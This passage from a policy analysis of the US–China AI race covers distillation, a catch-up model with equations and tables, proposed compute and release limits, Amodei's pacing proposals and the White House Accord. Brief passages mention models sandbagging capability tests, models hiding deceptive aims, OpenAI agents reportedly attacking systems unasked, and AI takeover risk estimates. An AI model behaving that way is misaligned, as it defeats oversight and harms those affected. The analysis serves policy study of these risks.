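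Labs can publish less, but the leader would lose too. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese labs lead the world in efficiency research, including DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. American labs can use such methods because Chinese labs publish them. ChinaTalk argues that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, so if both countries stopped publishing, China would probably lose more. Universities in both countries would also lose.

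Suppliers spread capability by selling to more than one lab. Frontier developers pay high prices for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the result. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A follower that waits can buy the same training materials for less. Labs could demand exclusive contracts, but they would have to pay suppliers for the lost sales. Governments could require export licences, though a dataset is much easier to send abroad unnoticed than a server.

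Staff who leave take their knowledge of which experiments worked and which failed. Employment contracts, security vetting and visa rules can limit this, but American AI depends heavily on researchers from China, many of whom could work elsewhere. Hindustan Times reports that people of Chinese origin make up more than half the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* cites Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, while China is trying to bring its own researchers back.

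A rule against hiring Chinese researchers would therefore protect some secrets but also send talented people to the labs it was meant to hold back. Giving each employee, whatever their nationality, only the secrets their work requires would have fewer drawbacks.

### Open weights and China's own controls

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download the whole model, and nobody can take it back. A government could forbid such releases, but an American ban would keep little from China now because the best open-weight model is Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 337 on a general index and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 323.

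Other countries would lose more. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) argues that countries outside the United States and China can get near-frontier AI mainly because open models catch up within months. If American companies stopped releasing weights, these countries would probably rely more on Chinese models.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese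 AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

This is strategic exclusion in the other direction, although the draft leaves a lot open. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and so distil them. The controls would matter more for unpublished methods and for Chinese companies that want to run restricted models in foreign data centres. Beijing could also use the controls to slow the release of open weights if it came to think they were helping its rivals.

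### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the lead rather than the catch-up time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that the catch-up time is harder to estimate because it depends on future progress.

Estimates vary widely even on the simpler measure. NDTV reports on a study by the UK's AI Security Institute that compared Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them kept private so that developers couldn't train on the questions.

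| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, general index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026, average | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, average | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | A Chinese model on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cited by NDTV | Chinese open-weight models, 2026 | 4–7 months |
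| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The choice of test explains much of the spread. Open models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, which suggests that public scores overstate their ability. A model can also be close to the frontier in general ability but further behind in a particular field, such as cybersecurity.

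The measured lag also grows by a day every day between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Release dates don't show how long labs used models internally before selling them. ChinaTalk thinks American labs hold models back for longer than Chinese labs do, so it adds two months to the American lead.

Rankings can also change when the tests do. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that the model scored 55, three points behind the leader, on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In November, Tom's Hardware put Kimi at 47 and the leader at 65. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis had changed its method and Anthropic had released a stronger model. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, designed for comparisons over time.

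The overall lag is probably longer than three months. Private benchmarks and cybersecurity tests better measure the capabilities that worry governments, and both suggest a lag of six months or more.

### How much followers gain

IFP derives its 13 months from the 16-fold American advantage in compute, and estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of them.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, each worth 3.25 months if all are worth the same amount of time. Recovering 6.5 months is like gaining two doublings, or four times as many chips, which is how 80,000 Hours describes the effect. IFP based its distillation estimate on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments in training small models on the output of its R1 reasoning model.

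In those experiments, DeepSeek could see all of its own model's reasoning, and the student models were small. A Chinese lab that distils Claude has to extract the reasoning first and is training a much larger model, so the gain in months could be larger or smaller.

The 13-month figure is also sensitive to its inputs. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, the Qwen technical lead's range of 10 to 100 times as much compute gives an advantage of 11 to 22 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) instead equates ten times the compute with one to two years, which would make a 16-fold advantage worth about 14 to 29 months. American labs also serve many more customers, so their advantage in research compute may be smaller than their overall advantage.

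IFP's figures also imply that other kinds of diffusion, through papers, suppliers, staff and theft, contribute nothing, because 13 months minus 6.5 is 6.5, about the lag that 80,000 Hours reports. ChinaTalk suspects that following saves somewhat more than 6.5 months because of these other channels, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of them. But if the true lag is closer to nine months when unreleased models are counted, and the compute lead is 13 months, all kinds of following combined save only about four months.

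Other estimates don't settle the matter. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, told Hindustan Times that without distillation a gap of three to six months could almost double. That is close to IFP's view, but Khan isn't an independent source, because he co-wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with Fist and others, which sets out proposals from IFP's own work. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives more credit to Chinese innovation and argues that distillation can improve models only so much. thezvi likewise thinks that distillation explains far from all of Kimi K3's improvement, and that much of it comes from the model's large size.

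ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other firms' models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. The new American defences will test more broadly whether rivals fall behind without distillation. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months if the defences hold. Tighter chip controls would make it hard to tell how much of any change came from blocking distillation.

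Following probably saves Chinese labs several months, perhaps half a year, but nobody knows how much of that saving comes from distillation. Cutting off distillation could also hurt the United States later. Zhang argued that labs that copy can keep closing the gap but will struggle to overtake the leaders. If more Chinese companies stop distilling, they may fall behind at first but later become more capable of leading.

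### Secrecy and safety research

Anthropic warns that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A follower can therefore copy a dangerous capability without its safeguards. If the leader also keeps its safety methods secret, the follower has to develop its own or do without them.

Labs can sometimes share safety knowledge, such as a test for deceptive behaviour or an account of what caused it, without revealing how to train a stronger model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* shares early research on how models come to act on aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment).

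Other knowledge is harder to divide because it helps with both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped turn language models into successful products. Similarly, a detailed account of how much AI speeds up a lab's research would help outsiders judge the danger, but it could also help rivals go faster. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment for this reason.

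Hiding a model's reasoning creates the same difficulty. Rivals can learn from the reasoning text how the model solves problems, but outside researchers may also be able to tell from it that the model is planning to deceive its users. Labs can show the full text to evaluators they trust, which protects the secret better than publishing it would. But everyone else must then rely on the evaluators' judgement, and researchers in a rival country, whose own models may have the same faults, are the least likely to get access.

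## How long a lead lasts when the leader slows down

If Chinese labs gain several months by following American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. People debating pacing often overlook this. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or China's unpaced projects will pull ahead. On that view, a six-month lead allows six months of delay. In Gan's model, a leader that halts completely has about 12 months before it is passed, and one that only slows down may never be passed.

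### How the follower moves

Gan measures capability with a number F, which rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. The leader's speed is:

speed of leader = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the leader's compute, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is with help from AI at level F. Gan assumes that φ rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. The exponent ε is one half, so going twice as fast takes four times as much research compute. Compute doubles every six months.

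The follower makes progress in two ways:

speed of follower = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, and G is the capability gap between the two countries. Diffusion closes a share δ of that gap each month and stops if the follower overtakes the leader, because there is nothing left to copy. In the full model, a grows with the follower's compute and capability, but Gan holds it constant to derive the catch-up time.

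Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks by a + δG each month. Own research removes the same amount every month, but diffusion removes less and less as the gap closes. After t months, the gap is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

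The ratio u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from own research at the moment the leader halts.

A follower that had been keeping pace was moving at a + δG₀, so the leader's raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. The follower would catch up in that time at a constant speed, but it slows down as it has less left to copy. The catch-up time divided by the raw lead is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. This ratio is close to 1 for a follower that copies very little, and it rises without limit the more the follower relies on copying.

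### A six-month lead

Gan takes the inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2 and u is about 3.9. Diffusion then provides 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress.

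Call the starting gap 100 points. To stay six months behind, the follower must gain 16.7 points a month, of which 13.3 come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. If the leader halts, the formula gives this path:

| Months after the halt | Gap (points) | Follower's speed (points a month) | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 80% |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 70% |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 55% |
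| 9 | 12 | 5.0 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in six months and needs another six for the rest.

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's model, so it isn't evidence that China would take a year. The model calculates what share of the follower's progress must come from diffusion if its inputs are right, and that share is very sensitive to the length of the lead. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

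Nobody knows the lead that precisely. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that a US government study in May found a gap similar to the eight to ten months on private benchmarks. America's lead has also shrunk without any policy of slowing down. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of Chinese open-weight models at six to ten months for most of 2025, but at four to seven months by July 2026, a drop of two or three months.

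### Slowing down without being passed

If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap G changes by v − a − δG each month. The gap therefore moves towards (v − a)/δ, where the leader and follower progress at the same speed. If v is at least a, the gap never reaches zero. If v is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader reaches the end of the takeoff period first.

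In the six-month example, *a* is about a fifth of the leader's original speed, so the leader could slow down by almost 80% and the follower would never pass it. If the leader slowed by half, the gap would shrink from 100 points to 50 after a year and eventually settle at 37. In the earlier two-country example, country A lost its whole lead in a year at half speed, because B's progress didn't depend on A's.

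This leaves the leader less room to stop. With a gap of 37 points, the catch-up time is a little under seven months, compared with 12 months at the start. At exactly a fifth of its original speed, the leader would be 20 points ahead after a year and only 4 points ahead after two. It would still be winning then, but it could hardly risk pausing for a few weeks if a model behaved dangerously.

In the full model, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, the leader can match that pace with 1.7% of its full-speed capability research compute. At full speed, capability research uses half of the leader's compute, so the leader needs about 0.86% of its total compute to match the follower. If it uses only 0.5% for capability research and 25% for safety, the follower overtakes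 it after about 20 months.

A leader near the minimum would have almost no margin. Gan finds that a leader that spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety stays ahead throughout takeoff, but at one point the follower is only 4.5 months from catching up. Even if the leader never slows down, the follower gets within 9.9 months. Timing also matters, because a cap on monthly risk slows the leader most towards the end of takeoff, which lets the follower get within 1.5 months.

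*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also argues that a leader can slow down without falling behind, because America's main advantage is its compute rather than its lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That might make the American lab's research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, close to what Gan's square-root rule would give. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's research speed with a fraction of its compute, or use twice as much compute for research and increase its lead.

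Increasing the lead this way would only work if the Chinese lab copied very little. In the six-month example, a leader with twice the follower's research compute moves about 1.4 times as fast as the follower's own research, and the gap shrinks from 100 points to about 11. Parrack proposes using the time to protect American labs from espionage, which would reduce the copying. Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might not slow progress much, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

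### What exclusion adds

Strategic exclusion can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's own research or by reducing diffusion. Chip controls mainly do the former, and better security and defences against distillation do the latter. Gan tests three changes in the full model:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Longest pause that keeps the lead (months) |
|---|---|---|
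| None | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Own research speed cut by 25% | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 15.2 |

These gains are small for such large interventions. Halving the growth of research capacity does little at first, because the follower keeps the capacity it already has. Its capacity would have doubled in a year without the restriction and still grows by 41% under it, so after 12 months the follower has about 71% of what it would otherwise have had.

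Halving diffusion adds the most time, but it is a much bigger change than cutting own research by a quarter. With constant speeds, halving either one raises the catch-up time to about 16 months. For small changes, Gan shows that a 10% cut in own research adds about a tenth of the raw lead, while a 10% cut in diffusion adds about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. In the six-month example, each adds 0.6 months. If the lead were four months and the catch-up time still 12, cutting diffusion would add twice as much time as cutting own research. With an eight-month lead, the reverse would be true. The choice between restricting chips and restricting knowledge therefore depends partly on the true size of the lead.

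The results probably understate the effect of exclusion that begins well before the slowdown. Gan applies each change from the start of the pause, with the same starting gap. If the leader instead halves diffusion a year earlier and keeps going at full speed, the gap also has time to grow before the pause. In the constant-speed example, it would reach about 155 points, and catching up would take about 21 months instead of 16.

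As a rough comparison, Tom's Hardware reports that a nine-month gap, which is a raw lead, is possible under this year's American restrictions. If the gap came entirely from reduced diffusion, and the follower settled nine months behind while moving as fast as the leader, the constant-speed formula would give a catch-up time of 18 months. Such a large gain depends on the defences holding until the gap settles, and on Chinese labs not replacing what they can no longer copy.

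A government may still not use the extra time to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be, nobody had a clear answer.

### Two kinds of American slowdown

ChinaTalk considers the same question for the US and China, without using Gan's equations. It looks first at restrictions on what labs use to build models, such as compute or AI that automates AI research. It also looks at a rule that lets labs keep building but makes them test new models for longer before releasing them. It concludes that the restrictions would reduce America's lead but probably not eliminate it, and that the release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might even widen it. If so, the US could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

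#### Restricting inputs

ChinaTalk argues that labs can give up a lot of compute without losing much capability, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies a rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute. At that rate, labs that gave up half their research compute would lose a little over three months of their lead, and labs that gave up three-quarters would lose their whole lead of about six and a half months. These figures leave out the benefit of giving Chinese labs less to copy.

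Gan's approach gives a similar answer for the smaller cut. Halving research compute reduces the leader's speed by 29%, and in the constant-speed example the gap settles at about 63 points instead of 100. The lost 37 points equal just over two months of progress at the old speed. ChinaTalk's conclusion looks sound for moderate restrictions, but for a cut of three-quarters it depends much more on China slowing down too. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare Chinese labs to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. This comparison holds only while most of the Chinese labs' progress comes from following the leader.

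#### Delaying releases

In Gan's model, the follower learns from the leader's best AI even if the leader hasn't released it, so release delays make no difference. Suppose instead that the follower can learn only from released models, and that the leader begins to hold each new model back for six months. Nothing new comes out for the first six months, so the follower narrows the gap with the best released model from 100 points to 31. Meanwhile, the leader gains another 100 points in private, which puts the true gap at 131. Once releases resume, the public gap grows back towards 100 points and the true gap towards 200.

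This supports ChinaTalk's reasoning that if following saves China about six months, waiting six more months for models to learn from would delay Chinese labs about as much as the slowdown delays American ones. But anyone judging by public benchmarks would see more than two-thirds of the American lead disappear in the first six months, which would make it hard for a government to keep the policy in place at that point.

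The delays would also do nothing to stop theft or to keep departing staff from taking ideas with them. They would give outsiders longer to prepare for a model, but they wouldn't slow the growth of capability inside the labs, so ChinaTalk doesn't count them as pacing. American labs would earn less under either policy, although ChinaTalk argues that the lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese labs.

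### How far to trust the numbers

#### The follower's own research

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, with a generic leader and follower that don't represent particular countries. Its weakest point when applied to China may be how little research the follower does for itself. The follower's own research matches what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, equivalent to a compute gap of nearly 60 to 1. Most estimates of the American compute advantage are smaller. If both countries spend the same share of compute on research, the square-root rule implies that a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute does research at a quarter of the leader's pace, and one with a ninth of the compute does research at a third of the leader's pace.

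Gan also calculates catch-up times for followers that copy less and do more of their own research. All start six months behind the leader and keep pace with it until it halts.

| Progress from diffusion | Own research, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time (months) | Catch-up time a year later, if the gap stays the same (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 | 8.6 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 5.9 |
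| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 | 3.3 |

With a compute gap of 16 to 1, China would be close to the second row and would catch up in about nine months. Parrack estimates that the leading American lab does research 1.9 times as fast as the leading Chinese one. That puts the Chinese lab's pace at 53% of the American lab's, and it would catch up in about seven months. If the lead really is six months, nine months is a safer planning assumption than 12, but a longer lead would take longer to close.

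#### Growing compute

The table's last column shows what happens if both countries pause for a year while their compute grows. The gap stays the same, but the follower closes it sooner after resuming because it has more chips. After a two-year pause, the catch-up time in Gan's main case is 5.7 months. The size of a country's lead is therefore not enough to determine how long it can safely wait.

A leader also keeps accumulating chips during a pause. In the main case, a leader that stops advancing for 36 months while the follower continues is overtaken, but it still reaches the end of takeoff first, less than four months after it restarts. This result depends on the follower's research being weak and on the leader buying chips throughout the pause. In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whatever either country does. In reality, companies that can't train new models might buy fewer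 chips, and a follower that sees a chance to overtake might buy more. Parrack also considers the possibility that China will pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate.

#### Hidden models and theft

If ChinaTalk is right to add two months to the American lead for unreleased models, the US could slow down for longer before losing its lead than public benchmarks suggest. But a halt in development might take longer to slow China, because American labs could keep releasing models they had already built. If Chinese labs started keeping their own best models private, the lead would be shorter than it looked.

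Gan's model assumes gradual diffusion, so it leaves out sudden gains from stolen weights. The AI Futures Project warns that without better security, China could obtain superhuman AI right after American companies build it. It argues that a slowdown could even give the US a larger lead at the superhuman level, if companies used the time to protect their models.

#### Followers that copy less

Several Chinese labs want to depend less on American ones. AI Under Heaven quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it didn't close the gap between originality and imitation. A person familiar with DeepSeek told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars. Chinese labs have thus followed American ones in what they build as well as how they build it, and they may find it harder to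 stop relying on American labs for direction than to stop distilling their models. But Epoch AI points out that catching up can make it easier to overtake the frontier later.

Exclusion could shorten the time a leader can pause if it pushes the follower towards independent research. Halving diffusion raises Gan's catch-up time to 14.9 months only because the follower does nothing to replace what it can no longer copy, and so falls further behind. If the follower instead does enough of its own research to stay six months behind, the catch-up time falls, reaching six months when it copies nothing. In that case, public benchmarks would still show a six-month lead, but the leader could pause for only half as long.

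## What an agreement to pace development would limit

A slowdown can last longer if the rival slows down too. The AI Futures Project estimates that an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades, compared with about a year if the United States paced development alone. The parties would first have to choose what to limit. Many proposals limit an input to capability, such as compute, and others rely on tests of finished models.

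### What the parties could limit

#### Training compute

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Scher and colleagues propose banning new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would rule out new training runs even at that scale.

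They would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. So a small group could still train small models in private, but it would need many hidden sites to train a large one.

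A cap on training compute leaves people free to use existing models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep making models more capable without more compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research on algorithms.

#### The share of compute spent on research

A government could instead limit how much of its compute a company uses to make models more capable. AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would keep earning money, and auditors working inside them would check how the compute was used.

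Companies could get around the limit by having customers do research for them. An outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell the data to that company, or the company could train on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project proposes banning both.

The safety share is harder to police because most research improves both safety and capability. AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used this compute for capability research would then be paying for research that its competitors could use too. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5% while regulators work out the rules.

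Some safety research would also make models more capable. AI Futures Project counts this as equivalent to another 5% of compute for capability research, bringing the effective share to 10%. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, cutting the share from 50% to 10% would slow research by about 55%. But if total compute keeps doubling every six months, 10% of it after 14 months would equal the original 50%. Research would then be as fast as it was just before the limit began, though slower than it would have been without the limit.

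#### The AI that researchers use

A rule could slow recursive self-improvement by making researchers wait before using new models. AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait.

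If the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, researchers who wait 14 days will have a model whose time horizon is about 8% shorter than the newest model's. With a 90-day wait it would be 43% shorter, and with a nine-month wait 82% shorter. These differences would be smaller if the rule itself slowed progress.

A waiting period has the most effect if AI is speeding up research a lot, so people who doubt that it is have less reason to object. The wait also means the public would probably get new models before a company's own researchers could use them. But eventually a nine-month-old model will be able to do most of the research, so the rule delays recursive self-improvement without preventing it. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with practice.

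#### Capability and risk

A regulator could test models directly and block any that exceed a set level of capability without good enough safeguards. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers this to caps on compute, and that he would let a qualified agency set the levels. A company couldn't get around such a limit by using a more efficient algorithm, because its model would still do well on the test.

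However, companies could train their models to do badly on the test. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks, to bring out hidden abilities, and by having other AIs search the company's research for signs of cheating. Regulators would also need access to models that companies use only internally.

AI Futures Project would eventually like governments to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1% a month. A company could then move faster by using safer methods, an incentive that a limit on compute wouldn't provide. In its example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and this system reduces that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

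A monthly maximum doesn't limit total risk, though. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month would reach a total risk of 40% after about 17 months and 66% after three years, so the maximum would have to fall if takeoff lasted longer. The estimates would also depend on judgement. Companies would press assessors for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Limits on compute shares are cruder but harder to abuse in this way.

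#### Everything at once

The simplest limit is a full pause. AI Futures Project says the US government could order one at home with almost no preparation, by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. It sees this as a stopgap. During the pause, companies could still stockpile training data and find cheaper ways to run existing models.

An international pause would be harder to arrange quickly. Without equipment to show a rival what its AI chips are doing, each country might have to switch most of them off.

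Chips also accumulate during a long pause. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project warns that if an agreement broke down, countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. At Gan's rate of growth, compute would increase tenfold in 20 months and a hundredfold in 40. By the square-root rule, research would then run about three times as fast as before the pause in the first case and ten times as fast in the second.

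### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026, Amodei argued for pacing on two grounds. AI was starting to speed up its own development, and AI agents from OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
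2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right" without backing any particular policy.

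The third step is the least developed, and the measures taken or proposed towards it do not yet limit what either country can build. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again pairs this step with export controls and welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends that the two governments also use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

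#### Can competitors agree to slow down?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. A private agreement to train models later, or to make them less capable, could look like such an agreement. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The law is an obstacle to private agreements on pacing. No such agreement is needed for a company to delay its own model or for Congress to make every company wait. The difficulty is what to do until Congress acts. The Indian Express quotes Amodei's argument that companies should work together on voluntary standards while legislation is under way, because AI is advancing quickly. Shared safety tests are probably easier to defend in court than an agreed limit on the pace of development, but such a limit would slow development more.

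#### What Congress would require

Amodei's November essay turns the plan into five principles for an American law. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and they report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test models and audit companies, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
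- Outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait.
- Regulators can block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Diario TI notes that the essay gives no figures for the capability thresholds. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the fifth principle would have stopped any existing model.

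thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that they would force companies to do much. The major labs already test their models, and a company that didn't want to cooperate could write a risk report that met the law's requirements and revealed little. He also says that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are an example of the problem.

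#### Protecting the leaders

Critics say such rules would protect the companies already ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that frontier labs can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules themselves. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who would have the power to stop it.

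Most start-ups would be exempt from Amodei's law, so the objection applies mainly to companies trying to reach the frontier. For them, the effect depends on the kind of limit. If every company may use 5% of its compute for capability research, the company with the most chips keeps its advantage. But if a regulator holds every model below the same capability threshold, companies with weaker models can keep improving them until they catch up. Amodei's law would add costs for a new competitor, but a strict threshold could hurt Anthropic more.

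Anthropic also has commercial interests. It has confidentially filed draft papers for a possible stock market listing, according to Outlook India, and investors might value rules that made its position more secure. These interests are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the thresholds, and Amodei also argues that self-regulation isn't enough. But they don't show that the thresholds are unnecessary.

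#### Would companies use the time?

Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic has started with much less than that. Mynavi News reports that the company has postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. If its safety and security measures aren't good enough by January, it will wait longer. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

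Anthropic can reverse all of these measures, which Amodei describes as experiments. Kokotajlo doubts that even a delay of a few months would be enough. A model could hide its real aims from its developers, and researchers might have to stop and redo their work several times before reaching superintelligence. The length of a delay is therefore a poor guide to its value. A required minimum share of compute for safety research would at least make companies do some work on the problem, although AI Futures Project admits that it is hard to reward good long-term research.

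### What the White House Accord commits companies to

American companies' main joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign.

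The one-page document describes four layers of checks. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

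President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. None of its four layers limits compute, the use of AI in research or how fast capabilities grow, so a company could follow all of them without slowing the training of its next model.

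Amodei considers the Accord similar to his first step, and outside auditors could later help enforce a limit. But the signatories will develop the standards themselves, and the document allows for those standards to become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." People who object to companies setting the terms therefore have a stronger case against the Accord than against Amodei's bill, which would give the decision to a public agency.

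### The AI Futures Project's two plans

#### Starting in the United States

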